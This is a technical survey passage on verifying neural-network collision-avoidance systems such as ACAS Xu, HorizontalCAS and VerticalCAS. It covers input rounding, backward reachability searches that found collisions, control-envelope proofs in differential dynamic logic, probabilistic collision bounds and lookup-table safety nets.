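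The idea of rounding came from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021). If the system rounds every input to a grid before the network runs, the network can receive only finitely many inputs, and a computer can try them all. Jia and Rinard trained two networks of the ACAS Xu type and used a grid with 860,672 points. Running the larger network on every point took 0.87 seconds, and the outputs can be used to check any number of open-loop properties. ReluVal took 171 seconds to check one property of the same network without rounding.

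Bak and Tran extend this to the closed loop. They describe each state by the relative position, the aircraft's heading and the two speeds. In these coordinates, the movement of both aircraft during one second of a given turn is linear, so a computer can reverse it exactly. They represent sets of states as star sets, described in the previous section. Before applying the networks, they round the coordinates and convert them to the distance and angles that the networks expect.

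The search starts from every possible near mid-air collision, defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet when τ is 0. If the last advisory was "strong right", the program first undoes one second of a strong right turn, which gives the set of states the aircraft might have come from. Five networks could have been active then, one for each earlier advisory. The program runs each of them on every rounded state in the set and keeps only the states where the network outputs "strong right". It then repeats the process from those states.

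Each branch of the search can end in two ways. If no states remain, nothing leads to that collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, they are outside the system's range, and the branch has found an ordinary starting state from which the rounded system flies into a collision. The program then replays the encounter with the original networks and without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. Otherwise the program halves one of the grid spacings and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

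Working backwards lets the search begin with a small set and can avoid some false alarms. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example with a robot and an obstacle. The enlarged forward set overlaps the obstacle, but the backward set shows that the robot's starting position is safe.

Bak and Tran's assumptions favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict".
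- The intruder flies straight.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.

Real conditions are harder than those Bak and Tran assume. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that transponder signals give only a rough direction to the intruder and that TCAS allows five seconds for a pilot to respond. A proof under Bak and Tran's assumptions would therefore be only a first step towards showing that the system is safe, but a collision under them is stronger evidence that it is unsafe, because neither faulty sensors nor a slow pilot can explain it.

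### The collisions

The first attempt used a coarse grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision zone. With 11 ranges for the aircraft's speed, 12 for the intruder's, 240 headings, five previous advisories and two vertical cases (τ fixed at 0, or counting down), this gives

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. These are four of the encounters found with this grid and finer ones:

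| Encounter | Aircraft's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 140 | 1,113 | 58 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 61 |
| Fast aircraft | 964 | 1,198 | 75 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 |

In the first encounter, the system recommends a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range, which would probably require retraining the networks.

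The tail chase is more troubling because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind and to the left, on a path that crosses behind the aircraft. If both flew straight, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart, as calculated from the published starting positions and speeds. When the intruder is still about 54,500 feet away, the system recommends a weak right turn. It keeps the aircraft turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, and brings it back into the intruder's path. The two aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

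Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran observe that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at roughly the speed of sound, so the tail chase is unlikely for most unmanned aircraft. The slow-intruder encounter involves more ordinary speeds, about 76 and 266 miles per hour. Late in that encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network can produce very different outputs for them. Bak and Tran consider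 this jump the likely cause of the collision. An open-loop property could require the same advisory on both sides of the jump, but none of the ten original properties does.

### How often random simulation finds them

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would find collisions. For each vertical case, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations, with starting states drawn evenly from the full operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 simulations. When vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none. Collisions are rarer in the second case because the aircraft must also be close together when τ reaches 0.

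Simulation can therefore show that the system is unsafe, but it gives a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous. The backward search found same-altitude collisions with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second and, in a different encounter, with the aircraft flying at 882. In the same-altitude simulations, every collision involved an intruder flying at least 928 feet per second and an aircraft flying at most 452, so an engineer relying on them might conclude that only slow aircraft facing very fast intruders are at risk.

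Rates like these depend heavily on the assumptions. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) ran similar simulations at equal altitude with an intruder that turned at a constant rate. Collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent as with an intruder flying straight.

### What the proof about rounded states covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million partitions and took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies to very few flights, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The search at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per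 second found the collision listed above, at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also tried the speeds that HorizontalCAS uses, 200 and 185 feet per second, and the rounded ACAS Xu system passed in 60.6 seconds. Even if all 128 processors were busy throughout, that is little more than two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for Julian and Kochenderfer's smaller networks. However, Bak and Tran's proof covers a system that rounds the state before each run, while Julian and Kochenderfer's covers the networks as they are.

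A proof that the rounded system is safe does not imply that the original is safe. If the boundary between "weak left" and "clear of conflict" runs through a grid cell, the rounded system gives every state in the cell the advisory for the cell's centre, say "weak left", while the original system gives some of those states "clear of conflict". From those states, the aircraft follows a path that the proof does not cover. A finer grid makes such cells smaller but does not remove them. The problem does not affect collisions that the program reports as real, because it first replays each one with the original networks.

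Developers could close the gap by making the aircraft's software round the state in the same way, so that the proof applies to the system in flight. That system would behave like a very large lookup table but store only the small networks and compute each entry when needed. Verification would only require running the networks, so their size and architecture would matter much less. Jia and Rinard add that engineers could run these checks on the software or hardware that will fly, which avoids errors from differences in how computers round numbers. In their tests, rounding the inputs made the network about 2% slower.

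Rounding usually reduces performance somewhat, because the system can no longer distinguish between states in the same cell. The method also depends on having few inputs, because each additional input multiplies the number of grid points. Rounding does not make an unsafe design safe, and the rounded ACAS Xu system still had collisions over the full range of speeds.

Another gap is that Bak and Tran check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision zone in half a second, so they could enter and leave it between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets slightly, but the published proof does not include this step.

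### Closed-loop tools in 2026

Sheikhi and Bak proposed the closed-loop ACAS Xu system as a benchmark. Its eight tests range from one that varies only the intruder's starting position to one that covers all positions, headings and speeds. They judged full verification of the last test to be beyond the tools of 2023. Bak and Tran had already found collisions within that range, so a correct tool could only disprove safety in that test. Optional variants add position errors of 100 feet, imprecise turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second.

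ARCH-COMP, the main competition for closed-loop tools, did not include any of these tests in 2026. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) give the results of four tools on 12 problems, including cruise control, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking. The problems and nearly all the answers were the same as in 2025. The controllers have at most about a thousand nodes and 12 inputs.

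The only collision-avoidance problem concerns a vertical system. The intruder's starting altitude relative to the aircraft varies by just 4 feet, the aircraft has four possible climb rates, and the specification covers ten seconds. Three tools attempted a version in which the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. All three proved safety for two of the climb rates and found violations for the other two, in less than a second each. Like ACAS Xu, the system has several networks that take turns in control. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in way to handle this, so their developers wrote special programs for the problem.

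The computed sets can also grow quickly in other problems. In the docking problem, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance from another craft. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to prove it, and no tool solved the problem. Most tools also struggled with a controller that balances a pole on a cart. This controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so it takes 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after each range of starting values was reduced to 40% of its original width.

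Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trace such difficulties to a trade-off between two kinds of tool. One kind pushes a set of states through the network and the physical model step by step, losing precision as it goes. The other writes both as a single optimisation problem, which keeps the connections between them but becomes too slow for large networks. Their own program, CLIPPER, joins copies of the network and the physical model, one for each time step, into a single calculation. It analyses this calculation with the bound propagation and branch-and-bound of open-loop verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, splitting both ReLUs and ranges of the physical state. CLIPPER improved significantly on earlier tools, but Akinwande and colleagues still name scalability as the central obstacle for closed-loop verification.

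## Vertical collision avoidance without a time limit

Most closed-loop tools analyze a system for only a fixed number of steps. In another approach, people first prove which actions keep an aircraft safe forever, without reference to any network. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses one of those actions. Researchers have applied this approach to a system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending.

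### VerticalCAS and its nine networks

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for commercial aircraft. VerticalCAS is much simpler and is meant for research, not flight.

Its inputs are the intruder's relative altitude (up to 8,000 feet above or below), the vertical speeds of both aircraft (up to 100 feet per second up or down), the previous advisory, and the time τ (up to 40 seconds) until the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are also less than 100 feet apart vertically at that point.

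The system has one network for each previous advisory. Each network takes the other four inputs, has 270 ReLUs in six layers of 45, and scores nine advisories. The system issues the advisory with the highest score.

| Advisory | Required vertical speed (feet per minute) | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | any | none |
| Do not climb | level or descending | g/4 |
| Do not descend | level or climbing | g/4 |
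| Descend | at least 1,500 down | g/4 |
| Climb | at least 1,500 up | g/4 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | at least 1,500 down | g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | at least 1,500 up | g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | at least 2,500 down | g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | at least 2,500 up | g/3 |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft in level flight that follows "climb" with an acceleration of g/4 needs about three seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. After six seconds it has gained about 111 feet, just enough to clear an intruder at its original altitude.

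### Control envelopes

A control envelope is a rule that states which actions a controller may take in each situation. It usually permits many actions, so a single safety proof covers every controller that obeys the rule.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, give a deliberately simple example. A car must stay at a position p greater than 0, and its controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any v for which

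p + Tv > 0.

If p is 10 metres and T is 2 seconds, the car may reverse at any speed below 5 metres per second. Its position will still be positive when the controller next acts, so the same argument applies again. Because the argument works for any number of steps, the guarantee has no time limit. A condition that holds at the start and after every step, such as p > 0 here, is called an invariant.

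Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs. It describes systems that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. In this language, the claim about the car is roughly

T > 0 and p > 0 → [(control; motion)*] p > 0.

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every possible run. Engineers prove such formulas with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof while a person guides it.

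*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to extend such a proof to a neural network. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts with a proved envelope and its invariant. An existing technique, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a formula that gives the permitted actions for each situation. A verifier then searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but makes the network's output violate the formula. If there is none, the network always stays within the envelope, so the safety proof applies to it too.

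For the simple car, the specification is

p > 0 ⇒ p + T·N(p) > 0.

This open-loop property of the network N and the proof about the envelope together give a closed-loop guarantee with no time limit. The test can be stricter than necessary, because a network fails if it outputs a forbidden action anywhere in the invariant, even in a situation that would never occur in use.

### The formula for cruise control

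Teuber and colleagues demonstrate the method on a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let p be the distance between the cars and v the rate at which it changes, which is negative when the rear car is catching up. Let a be the rate at which v changes, which is positive when the rear car brakes, and B its value under full braking. The invariant is

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

If the rear car is catching up, v²/(2B) is the distance it gains on the front car while braking fully. The invariant therefore means that full braking would still prevent a crash.

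The envelope always permits full braking. It permits any other a within the car's limits if

p + vT + aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

The left side is the distance between the cars after T seconds, when the controller must act again. The right side is the distance the rear car would then need for an emergency stop. A further condition covers cases where the cars are closest between two decisions.

In the experiments, B is 100 and T is 0.1. Suppose p is 5 and v is −25. An emergency stop needs a distance of 3.125, so the invariant holds. If the rear car does not brake for the next 0.1 seconds, the distance shrinks to 2.5 and a crash becomes unavoidable. To satisfy the inequality, a must be greater than about 21.6.

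Teuber and colleagues trained a network with 256 ReLUs for this task and found that it chose forbidden actions for about 3% of its inputs. One such decision, close to the point just described, led to a crash in simulation. They then retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the verifier proved the network safe except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency-braking backup could take over.

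The final proof took 124 seconds. Of four closed-loop tools tried on the original network, only NNV proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states. The comparison leaves out the human work of proving the envelope, but that proof can be reused whenever the network is retrained.

### Splitting a curved question into linear ones

The cruise-control formula contains squares, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which works in four steps:

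1. Mosaic adds linear bounds around each curve. With B = 100, for example, v²/(2B) is at most 12.5 for closing speeds up to 50, so a distance of 12.5 is always enough at those speeds.
2. It divides the input space into regions that do not overlap, each with its own linear question. The cruise-control formula produces 20 such questions.
3. The verifier nnenum lists every part of a region where the network might violate the linear conditions. Within each part, no ReLU changes state, so the network is a linear function.
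4. An exact solver checks the original curved conditions in each part. It can replace the whole network with the linear function, so its only unknowns are the network's inputs.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the linear bounds. In one run on the original cruise-control network, it ruled out 1,889 suspected regions. Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete. They also tried six general-purpose solvers on the whole cruise-control problem, including the network, and none could solve it.

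The second step matters most for complicated formulas. A simple rewriting of the formula for one of the vertical networks could produce up to 39 trillion cases. Mosaic reduced these to about 19,000 questions.

### Results for level intruders

For the vertical system, Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X in 2017. They assumed that the intruder flies level. Their check covered the full range of relative altitudes and of the aircraft's own vertical speeds, and times τ from 6 to 40 seconds. Shorter times need no separate check because VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6 whenever less time remains.

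| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions | Hours to first counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
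| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the previous advisory is "climb" and the network switches to "strengthen descent to 1,500". A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although a different advisory would have avoided it. Late reversals are dangerous because an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute that reverses with an acceleration of g/3 needs almost five seconds to reach the required rate of descent. After six seconds, it is only about 33 feet below its starting altitude.

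The number of regions is a poor measure of danger, because each region is a set of inputs for which the network leaves the envelope in the same way. Prebet and colleagues used the same method on a network for highway driving and found nearly 15,000 regions. When they simulated inputs representing these regions, they found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard.

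The two "safe" results also exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, so they do not show that the network alerts whenever it should. They assume that the pilot follows each advisory with at least the required acceleration. When Teuber and colleagues searched part of the input space for climbing and descending intruders, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

The table has no result for the ninth network, which the system uses when the previous advisory is "clear of conflict", as it normally is when an encounter begins. The system also switches networks when its advisory changes. After "do not climb", it may recommend "descend", and a network that failed the test then produces the next advisory. The two proofs therefore do not guarantee a safe encounter, even when the intruder flies level.

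### The earlier check of safeable regions

Julian and colleagues had already tested VerticalCAS networks against requirements based on Jeannin's work. They call an advisory safeable if the aircraft can follow it until the next decision and still avoid the intruder, switching at that point to the strongest climb or descent available if necessary. If a system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, it avoids every intruder that starts in a safeable region.

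The boundaries of these regions are curved, and Reluplex accepts only linear conditions. Julian and colleagues replaced the curves with straight segments, chosen so that the unsafe side could only grow. They also divided the aircraft's vertical speed into 100 narrow ranges. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine processor threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them (about 9%). Roughly two-thirds of the counterexamples involved "clear of conflict" advisories, which Teuber and colleagues later excluded.

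Some of these counterexamples revealed real faults, such as advising "clear of conflict" when a collision was imminent. Many others occurred where the network switches between "climb" and "descend". In some situations, the region where only "climb" is safeable touches the region where only "descend" is safeable at a single point. The network would have to switch at exactly that point, which Julian and colleagues considered too strict for any trained network. A more precise verifier would not help, because the requirement itself causes the problem. They suggested checking only situations in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network a region in which to switch.

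Precision does matter in other cases. Teuber and colleagues could prove the "do not climb" network safe only because Mosaic rechecked the doubtful regions exactly. Linear bounds alone left false counterexamples.

### Bounding the chance of a collision

A worst-case proof treats a very unlikely collision in the same way as a likely one. If pilots can respond late or in the wrong direction, some sequence of events will probably lead to a collision whatever the network recommends. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore calculated an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of the Reluplex papers.)

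The analysis used smaller VerticalCAS networks, with 125 ReLUs each, and a random model of both aircraft. The intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The aircraft receiving advisories responds to each one a second late, and 20% of the time it accelerates in the wrong direction.

As in Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for the horizontal system, the method works with cells c and the sets A(c) of advisories possible in them. Cells in which a near mid-air collision occurs have probability 1. For every other cell, the limit is

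P(c) = the largest value, over all a in A(c), of p₁P₁ + p₂P₂ + … + pₙPₙ.

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible movements after advisory a. P₁ is the highest limit among the cells that the first movement could reach, and so on. Because each P is the highest limit, the result is never below the true probability under the model.

The cells must be small for this to be useful. In a test with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first division into cells gave a limit of 1, which is uninformative. Splitting the cells where the outcome was most uncertain reduced the limit to 0.0268.

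The calculation for the full system took about ten days on nine processor cores. If an encounter begins 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every starting state. It is below 0.0473 if both aircraft begin in level flight. Unlike the results of Teuber and colleagues, these bounds cover "clear of conflict" advisories and intruders that climb or descend.

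The 6% limit applies to the worst starting state under a pessimistic model of the pilot, so it is not an estimate of the actual collision rate. An actual rate of 6% would be far too high for a system in service. The original lookup table gave similar probabilities under the same model, which suggests that much of the risk comes from the assumed behaviour of the aircraft and not from the networks. The guarantee holds only under those assumptions, and a different model of the pilot would give different limits.

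### Work since 2024

An envelope can also protect a system whose network fails verification, if software checks each action during operation and replaces any outside the envelope. Prebet and colleagues tested this on their first highway network, which crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations when the car in front made an emergency stop. With the check in place, it never crashed. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also derives such checks from proved controllers. The approach needs a safe replacement action, which is easier to find for a car that can brake than for an aircraft that must choose between climbing and descending.

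Prebet and colleagues also trained a second, smaller network, which had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with emergency stops. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from them produced thousands of crashes. In a few of these, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof had ruled out. Those crashes happened because the simulator's time steps were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

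Finding an envelope and proving it safe usually takes expert work, which several projects aim to automate. *CESAR* (2023) computes the conditions under which each action is safe, for example when a train may accelerate and still stop in time. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachability analysis over a limited time to find an invariant, then proves in differential dynamic logic that it holds without a time limit. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) asks a language model for a simple control strategy and the assumptions behind it, in a form suited to translation into formal constraints.

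The original method also assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the method to cover small errors in sensing, computation and the execution of commands. It treats control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other introduces errors within set limits. A proof must show that the first player can keep the system safe whatever errors the second introduces.

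## A collision-avoidance network backed by a lookup table

All the collision-avoidance networks described so far imitate a lookup table that engineers had already computed. Engineers can therefore compare a network with its table and store the table's answers for the inputs where they differ. The system checks this small store, which they call a safety net, before it runs the network. The combined system gives the same advisories as the table and should need far less memory than the full table, which is too large for most aircraft computers.

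### One encounter, step by step

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems at the German Aerospace Center for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the open-source research systems from the previous two sections. Let T(x) be the table's advisory at a grid point x, and N(x) the network's. Before flight, a program runs the network on every grid point and fills the store S:

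S = all grid points x where N(x) ≠ T(x), each with its advisory T(x).

In flight, the system's advisory is

H(x) = T(x) if x is in S, and N(x) otherwise.

Outside S the network agrees with the table, so H(x) = T(x) at every grid point. This holds for any network, but a less accurate one needs a larger store, and one that was wrong at every grid point would need the whole table.

Suppose the previous advisory was "weak left", τ is 10 seconds, and an intruder is 9,600 feet away at an angle of 20 degrees, with a relative heading of −170 degrees. The system first rounds this state to the nearest grid point, which is 9,000 feet, 18 degrees and −171 degrees. It then looks up that point in the store for "weak left" and 10 seconds. If the table gives "strong left" there and the network gives "weak left", the store has an entry, and the system issues "strong left" without running the network. If the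 intruder were 10,400 feet away instead, the nearest grid distance would be 11,000 feet. If the network and the table give the same advisory at that point, the store has no entry, so the system runs the network and issues its advisory.

The whole process takes about 20 microseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs a new advisory only once a second.

### Comparing the network with the table over boxes

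The design originated with Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, who applied it to ACAS Xu and filled the store in a different way. They divided the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners. A box passes if

{advisories the network can give anywhere in the box} ⊆ {advisories the table gives at the corners}.

All other boxes go into the store. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give the same one throughout. In the rest, the network may give any of the advisories at the box's corners.

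DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bound propagation, first verified 77% to 79% of the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then ran for two to three days on the rest. The table compares three network designs. Agreement is the share of lookup-table entries for which the network gives the same advisory.

| Design | Agreement | Below 20,000 feet | Below 500 feet | Exact solvers (hours) | Failed boxes, of 304,000 |
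|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ACAS Xu design | 93.2% | 82.4% | 68.3% | 63 | 24,057 |
| Slightly larger, 50 nodes per layer | 95.4% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 48 | 6,912 |
| Layers narrowing from 128 to 16 nodes | 95.8% | 89.2% | 75.6% | 56 | 1,664 |

The overall agreement of about 95% is misleadingly high because most of the table is easy to imitate. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of its advisories are "clear of conflict", compared with 15% below 5,000 feet. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in five of the original 45 networks. These matched the table at 92% to 99% of the points where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where its advisory is a turn. One cause is that the table's scores jump sharply at short range, in places from 0 to 15,000, and a small network tends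 to smooth them out.

The 304,000 boxes cover only τ = 0, with the aircraft at 438 feet per second and the intruder at 414. Damour and colleagues argue that this is usually the worst case because slower aircraft mostly receive similar advisories, but do not prove it. Covering every speed would take about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need about eight months for the second design.

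The published memory figures are too high. Damour and colleagues give 122.4 MB for the networks of the second design and 217.8 MB for those of the third, apparently because they counted the 45 networks twice. The second design's 45 networks have 713,475 weights and biases in total, which take about 2.9 MB at four bytes each. The third design's networks take about 5.1 MB. Other sources support the smaller figures. Jia and Rinard give 2.4 MB for the original networks, and slides by Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's co-authors, give 3 MB.

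The stores take 162 kB for the second design and 39 kB for the third. These figures include only the corners of the failed boxes, not the table entries the system would need inside them, and they cover only one pair of speeds. If boxes at other speeds failed equally often, the second design's store would grow to about 20 MB, making it larger than the design's networks.

### Comparing them at every grid point

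Christensen and colleagues do not use solvers. Each of their 40 horizontal networks has 53,792 grid points and each of the nine vertical ones has 4,053,465, few enough for a program to run the networks on all of them. They train each network on the same complete grid. Overfitting, which engineers normally check for by testing a network on examples left out of training, does no harm here because the task is to memorise a finite table.

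They compared 120 network designs, training each one five times:

- three activation functions: ReLU and two smoother or leakier variants, GELU and LeakyReLU
- 2, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers
- 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes per layer
- two training targets: the table's scores for all advisories, or only which advisory is best

Networks with ReLU activations left the fewest errors to store, and three to five layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. Training networks to predict only the best advisory typically reduced the share of points that had to be stored at least tenfold, especially for small networks. Damour and colleagues had instead found that it lowered agreement from 96% to 76%, but they had tried it with only one network design.

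These are the results for the final systems, which use ReLU and 100 nodes per layer (1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes):

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 3 | 5 |
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
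| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Some of the horizontal errors probably come from the jump between −180 and 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran also suspected of causing a collision. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving the networks the sine and cosine of each angle, because these values do not jump.

They report that the horizontal system is almost a thousand times smaller than a pure table and the vertical system about 18 times smaller, but both figures use the 4 GiB needed for the full ACAS X table, which covers far more situations than either system. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of one advisory per point on each system's own grid, which needs no coordinates because the grid is regular. At one byte per advisory, this list would take about 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, in each case less than the safety net takes.

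The vertical system could be much smaller, because its store uses about 280 bytes per point. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a format with 17 bytes per point would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list, but not by a factor of 18. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone take more space than the list. The approach might save more space on a larger table, where each network represents many more points, but these results don't show that.

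### What happens between grid points

A comparison at grid points can miss errors that a comparison over boxes would find. Suppose the table and the network both output "weak left" at the adjacent grid points of 9,000 and 11,000 feet, but the network outputs "clear of conflict" between 9,800 and 10,100 feet. Only the box check detects this error, and it then stores the box.

Christensen and colleagues' system avoids this error because it rounds every state to a grid point before using the network, so the network never receives a distance of 10,000 feet. Like Bak and Tran's proofs, the guarantee applies only to a system that rounds its inputs.

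The horizontal grid has steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change the angle to an intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, that shifts its assumed position sideways by about 3,100 feet. The distance steps are much finer at close range, at 25 feet for distances under 100 feet.

It is also unclear whether rounding matches how the original system reads its table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original implementations interpolate by averaging the scores of the surrounding grid points, with more weight on nearer points, but Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest grid point. If the system interpolates, a safety net that rounds can produce different results between grid points.

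Interpolation would complicate the box check too. Take two neighbouring points, with the lowest score winning:

| | Weak left | Weak right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second point | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway between | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Halfway between two points in the lookup table, the interpolated advisory is "clear of conflict", although the table gives that advisory at neither point. A network that gave the same answer there would fail Damour and colleagues' condition.

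### The table as the specification

Damour and colleagues treat the lookup table as the specification. The table is part of the published ACAS Xu standard, so they argue that a system that always gives the table's advisories meets its requirements. They object that the ten properties of Katz and colleagues have no explicit link to that standard.

The table provides a required answer at every grid point, while the ten properties leave most of the input space unspecified. It can also expose errors the network introduced. Boniol and colleagues found that the original tables satisfy properties 7 and 8 for the previous advisories where the networks seem to violate them. A safety net would restore the table's advisory at any grid point where such an error occurs.

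Backing the network with the lookup table would not remove errors in the table itself. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on all five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 hold for every table, and property 8 holds for the one table to which it applies. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each fail for two or three tables.

These failures are weaker evidence of faults than they appear. Katz and colleagues wrote properties 5 and 7 for networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for that advisory satisfies both. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but Boniol and colleagues' method keeps only the best advisory, so they must have checked some modified version. Still, someone has to decide in each case whether the table or the property is wrong, which can't be done by comparing a network with the table.

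Even a perfect copy of the table would not guarantee that aircraft avoid each other. When Sydney Katz and colleagues analyzed VerticalCAS, they found similar limits on the probability of a collision for the table and the networks, so making the networks match the table everywhere would probably have done little to lower the risk.

Damour and colleagues' assurance case, a structured argument with about 120 elements for why the system should be acceptable, includes the objection that a correct copy of the table may not be enough. They respond by simulating the new system and the table side by side. This can reveal differences between the two, but it will not flag a collision that both allow. A follow-up, *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, relates such assurance cases to a standard then in preparation.

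### Copying the table without a network

If the system only has to match the table, it may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables exactly, using binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram finds an advisory by checking a series of yes-or-no conditions on the input, and it saves space by merging branches that lead to the same answers. Each table shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and all five together take about 12 MB.

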